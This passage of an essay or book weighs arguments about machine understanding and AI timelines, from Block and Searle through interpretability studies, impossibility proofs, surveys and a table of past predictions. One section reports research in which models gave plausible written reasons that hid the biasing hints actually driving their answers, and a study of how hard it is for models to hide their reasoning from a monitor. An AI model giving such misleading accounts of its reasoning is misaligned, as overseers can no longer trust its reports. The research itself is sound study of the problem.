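One objection is that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. Block replied that people might build a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is not the parents'. He compared his own machine, by contrast, to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant but are no evidence of the player's own skill.

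Block ruled out only one way of producing answers, and he did not require a machine to think as people do. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently.

The best reply to Block is that no such machine could exist. By his own rough count, an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The computer scientist Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation the laws of physics would allow. If a machine can store *N* bits, and speech carries *β* bits of information per second, the machine can last for about

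*t* = log₂ *N* / *β*

seconds. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, *β* is about 16.7, so each extra second of conversation multiplies the necessary storage by about 100,000. A store the size of the universe, packed far more densely than is realistic, would last about 37 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store reduces this to 27. With a more reasonable density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a store with a radius of one mile would last less than six seconds.

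Block had expected this kind of objection and rightly answered that his machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. But Shieber's figures mean that a real machine that converses sensibly for an hour can't be doing it all by looking up stored conversations. It could still combine a smaller store with clever tricks, as Block suggested. Researchers can look inside a given system to study how much it retrieves and how much it works out.

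### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) limited their argument to language models, meaning systems trained only to predict text. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

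The argument behind the story runs as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, such as the speaker's intention to ask for a window to be opened.
2. A language model's training data contain only the expressions.
3. The expressions alone don't contain enough information to learn the relation.
4. A language model therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it receives.

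Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained this way would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, so their argument is partly a version of the first complaint. They asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included six, seven and ten. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM" (language model). But OpenAI reported in May 2020 that GPT-3, which it had also trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few examples.

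The prediction failed because the third premise understates how much can be learned from text. People write about the world, so patterns in their writing reflect patterns in the world, much as lists of Othello moves contain enough information for a network to work out the board. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models trained only on text represented colour words in a way that partly matched how similar the colours look to people. A critic can reply that a learner could represent how words relate to each other and still not know which colour is red. But a learner that represents those relations well needs only a few direct links between words and things to connect the other words to the world, and pictures with captions supply many such links.

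Bender and Koller accepted that photographs, or records of what a program does when it runs, might let a system learn meaning. Developers now train leading models on pictures as well as text, and reward them for code that passes tests. The argument about systems trained on text alone therefore doesn't apply to these models.

### Dreyfus on know-how

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the early 1960s, was among the critics who predicted failure. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that skill rests on know-how that no set of rules captures. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor has named, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road without following a rule. People also need judgement to decide when a rule applies. If that judgement came from another rule, applying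 that rule would require a further one, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing give them a sense of what matters in a situation. Programs made of rules have no such sense, so he expected them to fail at tasks that require it.

Turing had already answered a similar argument in 1950. He wrote that our failure to find rules for human behaviour doesn't prove that there are none, because we could never know that we had searched enough. This reply is logically correct, but it did little to reassure people who had to write the rules.

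In 1992, Dreyfus reissued his book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. His main objection didn't apply to neural networks, because they learned from examples and didn't need anyone to state the rules, and he agreed that they could capture some of what he meant by know-how. But he argued that any set of examples is compatible with many kinds of similarity, so a network may group new cases with old ones in a way that people find absurd. He suggested that a network might need a brain-like structure, human needs and a human-like body to generalise as people do.

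Dreyfus was largely right about rules. Thirty million hand-written assertions did not give Cyc common sense, and the programs that later handled everyday language best were ones that learned from examples. His warning about generalisation was also sound. Marcus's copying network changed the final 1 of every odd number to a 0, generalising by a kind of similarity that fitted its examples but that no person would choose. KataGo's trouble with rings looks like another case of this.

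Dreyfus was too pessimistic about what it would take to do better. Language models have learned a great deal about which facts matter in a situation, without human bodies or needs. This may be partly because they learn from people who have both. Text records what people found worth mentioning, and developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which gives the models some of our sense of what is appropriate. A trained network is still a computer program that does arithmetic, so a digital computer can have a skill that nobody can write down as rules, which Dreyfus's early work gave little reason to expect. His claim about bodies may still prove right for physical work, where robots have made much less progress.

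### A network that learned to add on a clock

Block's distinction between retrieving answers and working them out is easiest to study in a small network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gave 37. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After much more training on the same sums, it got almost all the others right too.

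By then it was using trigonometry. It turned each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, and represented the angle by its cosine and sine. It combined the two numbers with the school formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and the matching one for sines. It then gave each possible answer *c* the score

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which is highest when *c* is correct. The network did this for five values of *k* and added the scores.

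A 12-hour clock shows why one value of *k* is not enough. For 9 + 5, the right answer is 2. With *k* = 1, this scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 both score 0.87, so a small error could make one of them score highest. With *k* = 5, the right answer still scores 1, but the neighbours score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing frequencies from the network. Removing any of the five made its answers much worse, while removing the others did no harm. They also found that the trigonometric method had been developing gradually well before performance on new sums suddenly improved.

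Before and after this change, the network gave the same right answers to the sums it was trained on, but it had gone from memorising the answers to calculating them. This is an example of Block's distinction in a real system. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks sometimes learned a different method for the same task, which parallels Block's point about Martians. But these were tiny networks, and the mathematics of their task was already well understood.

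### Planning and arithmetic in a language model

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. A single unit in a large network usually has many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using units that each tended to represent something recognisable, such as "rabbit" or "numbers ending in 6". They mapped how these units affected one another, then checked the map by strengthening or suppressing the corresponding patterns in the original model.

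In one experiment, the model had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the new line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a line leading up to that word. So although the model produces one token at a time, it had selected the final word in advance and chosen earlier words to lead to it.

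In another example, the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the total, while another determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. The second path partly relied on looking up single-digit sums in a memorised table. But schoolchildren memorise the same table, and a hundred entries that combine with other steps are very different from Block's list of complete conversations. The model also used the entry for 6 and 9 in other tasks, such as working out a journal's year from its volume number.

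This is good evidence that the model does more than retrieve whole answers, but it is selective. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts may not be typical. Even in those cases, they said, the account covered only part of what the model was doing.

### Stated reasons that did not produce the answer

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from text, separately from learning to add.

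Other experiments reached similar results without looking inside the models. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasoning to support it. In another test, the person asking the question suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

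Reasoning models do somewhat better. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25 percent of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39 percent of the time. Newer models may differ, but written reasoning alone is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

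The models may still have been reasoning, since people also give false accounts of their choices. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

Written steps are also more trustworthy when the model needs them to solve the problem. In the earlier example of the ball and the swapped cups, the positions a model writes down can be part of the calculation. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues found that models struggled much more to hide their reasoning from a monitor when the task was hard enough to require written steps. A model can do a sum like 36 + 59 without written steps, so an explanation it gives afterwards can be wrong without affecting the answer.

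### How far mechanism can settle the question

Block thought his machine lacked a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but he admitted he couldn't say exactly what it was. The network that does clock arithmetic applies a general principle, and Claude 3.5 Haiku combines partial results and plans ahead. Neither is the kind of machine Block described. But without a better account of richness, it is impossible to say whether they have enough of it.

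Gurnee and colleagues made a stronger claim in the title of a July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of the human mind, in which many specialised processes work separately and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. If language models have such a workspace, they resemble people in one more respect that some scientists consider important. This would show that they are conscious only if Baars's theory is right and a workspace is enough by itself for consciousness, whatever the system is made of.

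Searle denied that computation of any kind is enough for understanding. He would not have accepted that even a perfect simulation of a brain understands, so no discovery about the steps in a network's computation could have changed his mind. Someone who accepts the systems reply can treat each of these discoveries as evidence about what the system understands. The experiments can't resolve their disagreement about whether computation can be enough.

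Knowing how a system gets its answers is useful for the forecast because it helps to predict where the system will fail. Two networks may both get every sum in a test right, but if one has memorised the answers and the other calculates them, only the second can be expected to get new sums right. Researchers can now tell the difference in small networks, but in large ones they can do so for only some of what the networks do.

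## The claim that nobody knows a route to human-level AI

The claim that nobody knows a route to human-level AI is only about what people know now, so a method that nobody expected to work could still succeed. John McCarthy used the claim to argue that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

### McCarthy's missing ideas

In 2007 McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers thought human-level AI required new fundamental ideas, so its date was unpredictable. Elsewhere he said it might take five years or five hundred. His argument has two premises:

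1. Human-level AI requires fundamental ideas that nobody has had yet.
2. Nobody can predict when someone will have such an idea.

The first premise rested on McCarthy's view that a program could do only what its designers understood well enough to build in. If people did a task better than computers, or computers needed far more computation to match them, he concluded that the designers had not understood the task. They could try to understand it by studying human minds and brains, or by studying the problems the world presents. McCarthy called the two approaches a race in which "both racers seem to be walking", but he expected both to succeed eventually.

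Language models have undermined this view. McCarthy observed in 2007 that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Language models now learn a great deal from text, although their designers never figured out how reading works and still can't fully explain how the models do it. Programs can therefore gain abilities that their designers don't understand. Human-level AI may still need new ideas, but the designers' lack of understanding no longer shows that it does.

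The second premise is true of any particular idea, but people can still put rough probabilities on a date. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule for cases where one knows only how long something has lasted. If a wait has lasted *T* years, and the present is a random moment in it, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is

*t* / (*T* + *t*)

By 2007, it had been 51 years since the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name. The rule gives a 9 percent chance (5/56) of success within five years and a 91 percent chance (500/551) within five hundred. McCarthy's range is therefore about what someone should estimate if they know only how long people have been working on AI.

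The rule leaves out everything else people know, such as whether machines are getting better. McCarthy's argument also gives no reason to expect a long wait, because someone could have the missing idea tomorrow.

### Routes from computing power and brain research

Two papers from 1998 proposed routes that did not depend on an unpredictable insight. In one, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s and thought AI programs would keep improving as the hardware did.

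In *How long before superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying its number of nerve cells by the connections per cell, the signals per second and the bits per signal. He treated the result, roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, as an upper limit and Moravec's figure as the lower one. He suggested that if neuroscientists discovered the brain's learning rules and initial layout, engineers could copy both in software and let the system learn from cameras and microphones.

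Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $1,600 that does roughly 8 × 10¹³ simple calculations per second, though these are not quite the same unit as his instructions. But the card did not come with a human-level program. Training runs provide a stricter test, because both estimates imply a total for the computation a brain does in 30 years, which is about a billion seconds:

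| Estimate of the brain's speed | Operations in 30 years | A training run at least that large |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ per second (Moravec) | 10²³ | GPT-3 in 2020, about 3 × 10²³ |
| 10¹⁷ per second (Bostrom's upper limit) | 10²⁶ | xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, about 5 × 10²⁶ according to Epoch AI |

Neither model reached human level, so as much computation as a brain does in 30 years is not enough by itself, at least with the training methods developers used. A supporter of Moravec could reply that these models needed more computation because a brain starts with what evolution has given it. That may be right, but then Moravec's figure does not indicate how much computation is enough.

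Moravec was closer to the truth than McCarthy about the value of hardware. McCarthy believed the computers of 1977 were fast enough, but the large gains since 2012 have come from methods that would have been hopeless on those machines.

Brain research has contributed much less than Bostrom hoped. Brooks pointed out in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018) that researchers knew every connection between the 302 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* but could not simulate how those cells produce much of its behaviour. In 2024, however, researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation that predicted many of the cells involved in feeding. But a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many cells, and a map of connections does not show how those connections change during learning.

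Bostrom was right that neural networks could learn most of what they needed from rich data. But researchers found a workable learning procedure without first discovering how the brain learns, and the most useful data turned out to be text.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Some critics go further and say that no route exists. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training a system on data. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions, reasoning that if she could not succeed, real engineers could not either.

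Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof before attacking it. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes of a situation paired with what a person did in it. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*

Here *s* is a situation, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that would be suitable in it, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *ε* is a small margin. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are suitable, random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. Her method may even fail on most attempts. The proof runs as follows:

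1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for finding such programs.
2. Take a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces examples of an input *x* with a label *y*, which is 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to work out which.
3. Give Ingenia's method examples from this source. In the first case it can find a program that beats guessing, and in the second case no such program exists.
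4. Test the program it finds on fresh examples. A score clearly above 50 percent shows that the first case holds.
5. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But that problem is known to be intractable, so her method can't exist.

"Intractable" means that, under an assumption most computer scientists accept, any method that solves every instance of the problem will take an impractical amount of time once the instances get large enough.

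Guerzhoy objects to the third step. Ingenia's method only had to work on examples of human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a fast program can imitate, including one that scrambles its labels with a secret code. Her method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on scrambled labels. If it has to work on every possible source, the proof holds, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

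Guerzhoy shows the flaw by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the right labels for ImageNet photographs". Every step works as well as before, so learning to classify those photographs should also be intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same steps would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

This objection defeats the proof as it stands. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For instance, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language research, summarised the theorem with the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but successful machine learning always relies on such assumptions. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to images.

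A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out algorithms, including ones that encrypt messages, so human behaviour must contain patterns that no machine can learn. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do this on paper, and the patterns may become easy to learn if the data include the written steps. Without those steps the task is unnatural, since nobody could predict messages encrypted with a secret random key either. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, so the question remains open.

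McCarthy had already explained why results of this kind have little bearing on AI. People can't quickly solve every instance of an intractable problem either. They manage because the instances they meet usually have helpful structure, and a machine needs only to do as well as they do. Van Rooij concluded in a talk abstract, published by the Society for Mathematical Psychology, that existing systems are "at best decoys". Without a sound proof, that conclusion needs evidence about what those systems do.

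### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith claim more than van Rooij does. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue that no software of any kind will ever match even a crow's general intelligence. In simplified form, their argument is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level AI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
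2. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but argue that the mathematics needed to apply those laws to it is out of reach, as it is for turbulent air. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that overcoming this obstacle would take discoveries even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus.

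The second premise is mistaken because doing what a system does doesn't require predicting exactly what it will do. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but it can produce a year of realistic London weather. Similarly, a machine that replaces a nurse has to nurse well, but it doesn't have to predict what a particular nurse would have said at a given moment, since two equally good nurses would often say different things.

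Training also lets developers build a system without starting from a mathematical model. Nobody had a set of equations for English conversation when developers began to train language models. Landgrebe and Smith's book has a chapter on why machines would not master human language, including a section on why conversation machines are "doomed to fail". In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Five minutes is short, and imitating a person is not the same as doing a job, but the result would be very surprising if conversation were as far beyond mathematics as the book claims.

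The first premise is doubtful too, because chess and Go programs beat the best human players without emulating a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reject such alternatives for general intelligence, but to do so they have to show that no combination of other mechanisms could produce it.

The comparison with perpetual motion is also misleading. The laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, whereas general intelligence exists in billions of human brains, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model. This doesn't prove that engineers can produce it in software, but anyone who argues that they can't must explain why trial and error worked for evolution but can't work for engineers.

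More limited claims avoid these difficulties. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) argues only that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI. One of its examples is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that reached a very high level in the video game StarCraft II but at first could play only one of the three sides, on maps it already knew. This is evidence about particular systems, and later systems can overturn it. Sublime's argument is a version of the incapacity claim and has the strengths and weaknesses discussed in earlier sections.

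### Lessons from past failures

People who find the impossibility proofs unconvincing may still doubt that anyone knows a route, because so many earlier researchers wrongly thought they did. Brooks recalls Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that sixty people could write the program for a thinking machine in fifty years, or 3,000 person-years. Brooks estimated that AI research between 1956 and 2018 took at least a million person-years, over 300 times as much, and thought the field was still nowhere near its goal.

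David Chalmers drew a similar lesson from the history of AI in the 2010 paper that introduced extendible methods. He thought that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he distrusted forecasts based on hardware. He still put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust confident new ones, but they are weak evidence that human-level AI is centuries away.

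In replies to readers, Brooks compared AI with chemistry, which developed over many centuries with many wrong turns. People tried for thousands of years to turn lead into gold. He suggested that deep learning might be like Mendeleev's periodic table of 1869, a real advance that could have made people trying to make gold think they were getting close.

Other comparisons suggest a much shorter wait. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Within about a day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and the first reactor ran nine years later. Physicists had studied radioactivity for less than forty years when Szilard had his idea.

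It's easy to choose a comparison that gives the answer one wants, and even with a single comparison, the result depends on how one measures the wait. In 2018 AI was 62 years old, so Gott's rule gave a 14 percent chance of success within ten years. But if research causes success, it makes more sense to count research effort than years. If the total effort to date doubles every five years, the next five years will contain as much effort as the whole past, and the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in that time. The doubling time is illustrative, and later research may achieve less per person because the easy discoveries come first. Still, Brooks's million person-years could support either pessimism or optimism, depending on how fast the effort was growing.

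It is better to give these comparisons less weight as direct evidence accumulates. If someone has tested a robot in kitchens, the results are a better guide to what it will do there than a comparison with chemistry. In 1970 researchers had little except hopes and analogies to go on. By 2026 they had measured how machines perform on thousands of tasks, and in many fields they could see which failures had gone away and which had persisted.

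Brooks admitted to a reader that he and his colleagues had all decided that backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to change a network's weights, was a dead end. "We were wrong," he wrote. Researchers had known the procedure since the 1980s, and it later became the basis of nearly all successful AI. So in 2004 they already had an important part of whatever route they are now on, but most experts did not recognise it. The claim that nobody knows a route may sometimes mean only that nobody can tell which known method is the right one.

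### Asking the experts

The most widely quoted evidence that experts doubt current methods is the AAAI survey mentioned earlier, in which 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely to yield AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* (2025) reported this as a result about larger language models, but the survey's wording is broader. "Current AI approaches" could also include game-playing programs, symbolic systems and hybrids. The published result doesn't define that phrase or AGI. It also doesn't specify whether "scaling up" includes new kinds of training, and a respondent's answer could easily depend on that.

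According to AAAI, about 20 percent of the 475 respondents were students. Academics made up 67 percent and corporate researchers 19 percent, and 53 percent of all respondents were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent answered those on reasoning, and 31 percent those on robots and other systems with bodies. The 76 percent may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people. About 200 people gave the sceptical answer if as many answered the AGI question as answered those on reasoning, or about 110 if as few did as for robots.

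Digital Journal contrasts the survey with the forecasts of company leaders, and notes that these forecasts help justify enormous spending on hardware. Academics who work on other approaches have an interest in the opposite answer, so neither group is neutral.

Other results in the AAAI report suggest that many of the doubters had a route in mind. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The chapter on robots says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance, and that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence that scaling alone won't be enough than that nobody knows what else to try.

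The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to organise the report, gave Live Science a more specific reason for doubt. He said current approaches train large circuits in which signals pass only forwards, and that such circuits can represent some concepts only approximately, as "a glorified lookup table" with gaps. His example was the Go programs that amateurs can beat. His point, like the limit on sequential steps described earlier, applies better to a network that must answer in one pass than to a reasoning model.

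Experts give more optimistic answers to a different question, which is when human-level AI will arrive. For *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 231 experts in late 2023 whether scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI existed. Of these, 49 percent called it unlikely and 45 percent likely. In a much larger survey of AI researchers that year, by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Sarma and colleagues point out that this was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before.

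The Grace survey suggests that respondents had no firm view. When the researchers asked about the automation of all occupations, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than when they asked about all tasks. That gap is hard to justify, because both questions were about what would be feasible and an occupation consists largely of tasks. Sarma and colleagues say that even with the same definition, how a question is asked can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

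The Forecasting Research Institute published a newer survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in June 2026. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed, defined as a system better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records.

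These results are compatible with the AAAI survey, because someone can think that scaling will fail and still expect success by 2050 if she expects researchers to find what is missing. McCarthy held roughly this position, except that he thought nobody could know the date.

### AI that does AI research

If nobody knows the missing ideas, people could build machines to look for them. McCarthy was asked whether an AI system might raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI. He answered "I think yes", but said that in 2007 no system was good enough for the process to begin.

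Landgrebe and Smith object that only a system with human-level intelligence could design a more intelligent one, partly because it would need to persuade people to help. If so, automated research could not be a route to human-level AI, because it would require human-level AI first. But a system might find a better training method without being able to do everything a person can, such as nursing or repairing a pipe. It would also need little persuasion to get help from people who already want it to succeed.

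OpenAI is pursuing this route openly. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

For such research to become self-sustaining, each improvement must make the next one easier to find by a large enough amount. Suppose one improvement speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement *r* times as large, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total effect is

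1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5, the gains shrink toward zero and add up to twice the original gain. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else runs out, such as chips for experiments. Nobody has measured *r* reliably. It could fall as the easy improvements are used up, or rise as machines take over more of the work.

The parts of research that machines can't do limit how much AI can speed it up. If AI did 80 percent of research work instantly and people did the remaining 20 percent at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast.

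So far, the evidence is against a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80 percent of the code it adopted that May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Yet Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities rose by about 15 points a year on data up to December 2025, and about 14 a year on data up to September 2026. Progress should have accelerated sharply if writing code had been the main bottleneck. The index may measure very advanced abilities poorly, and models reach the public some time after the research behind them, so a recent acceleration might not show yet.

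*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a September 2026 article in Help Net Security, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours at OpenAI still needed human intervention.

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two open research questions from unpublished papers, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to show what such agents can't do, and newer models may do better. Still, the agents failed to reach conclusions that other experts had reason to accept, which is the part of research that matters most for finding McCarthy's missing ideas.

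## How dated predictions and bets have turned out

Both sceptics and optimists have made predictions that could be proved wrong. The table lists some of the best known, each made before it was tested. It leaves out the January 2025 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year, because nothing that happened in 2025 could have contradicted it.

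| Author | Date | Claim | Test | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | In about 50 years, judges will identify a machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of typed questions | Turing tests around 2000 | Wrong on the date by more than 20 years |
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Chess up to 1967 | Wrong; it took 40 years |
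| David Levy, chess master | 1968 | No program will beat him in a match within ten years | A match in 1978 | Right |
| Douglas Hofstadter | 1979 | Any program that can beat everyone at chess will have general intelligence | Deep Blue, 1997 | Wrong |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 1990 | A computer will beat the world chess champion by 2000 | Deep Blue, 1997 | Right |
| Mitch Kapor, software entrepreneur | 2002 | No machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 | The rules of his bet with Kurzweil | Open |
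| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | Radiology in 2021 | Wrong |
| Car and technology executives | 2017 | 18 forecasts about driverless cars, all due by 2025 | Brooks's yearly check | All wrong, by his account |
| Rodney Brooks | 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024 | Wrong on an ordinary reading; Brooks disagrees |
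| Rodney Brooks | 2018 | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Number of cities served | Almost certainly right |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's service in 2020 | Wrong |
| Yann LeCun | January 2022 | No model trained on text will ever learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | The same question, put to later models | Wrong |
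| Gary Marcus | May 2022 | AI will not manage three of five set tasks in 2029 | The five tasks | Open |
| Gary Marcus, in a bet with Miles Brundage | December 2024 | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten set tasks by the end of 2027 | The ten tasks | Open |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Software in September 2025 | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
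| Researchers in Finland | 2026 | Judges will spot a language model chatting in Finnish more often than chance | 36 games | Wrong |

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

McCarthy and others bet against Levy in 1968 and lost. Levy beat the strongest program of the day by 3½ to 1½ in 1978. In 1989, a much better program beat him 4–0. Levy's bet was a good forecast of how fast chess programs would improve, and he had not claimed that they could never win.

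In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculated that a chess program able to beat anyone might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would prefer to talk about poetry. Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that this had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½.

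Hofstadter had already changed his mind by then. In 1996, after Kasparov lost a game to an earlier version of Deep Blue, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it did not. He had conceded the premise behind his forecast. In a later profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said of Deep Blue's skill, "so what?" He had learned nothing from its victory about how Kasparov sees a chessboard. That is a reasonable complaint about the aims of AI research, but his 1979 forecast was about what machines would be able to do.

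McCarthy similarly complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if researchers had spent their time breeding fruit flies for races. He expected that a better understanding of how people play would lead to programs that needed far less computation. AlphaGo did need far less search than Deep Blue, but not because researchers had first come to understand better how people play.

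Language models affected Hofstadter more than Deep Blue had. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said some of his core beliefs were collapsing because he had thought machines like these were very far off.

### The Turing test and the Kapor–Kurzweil bet

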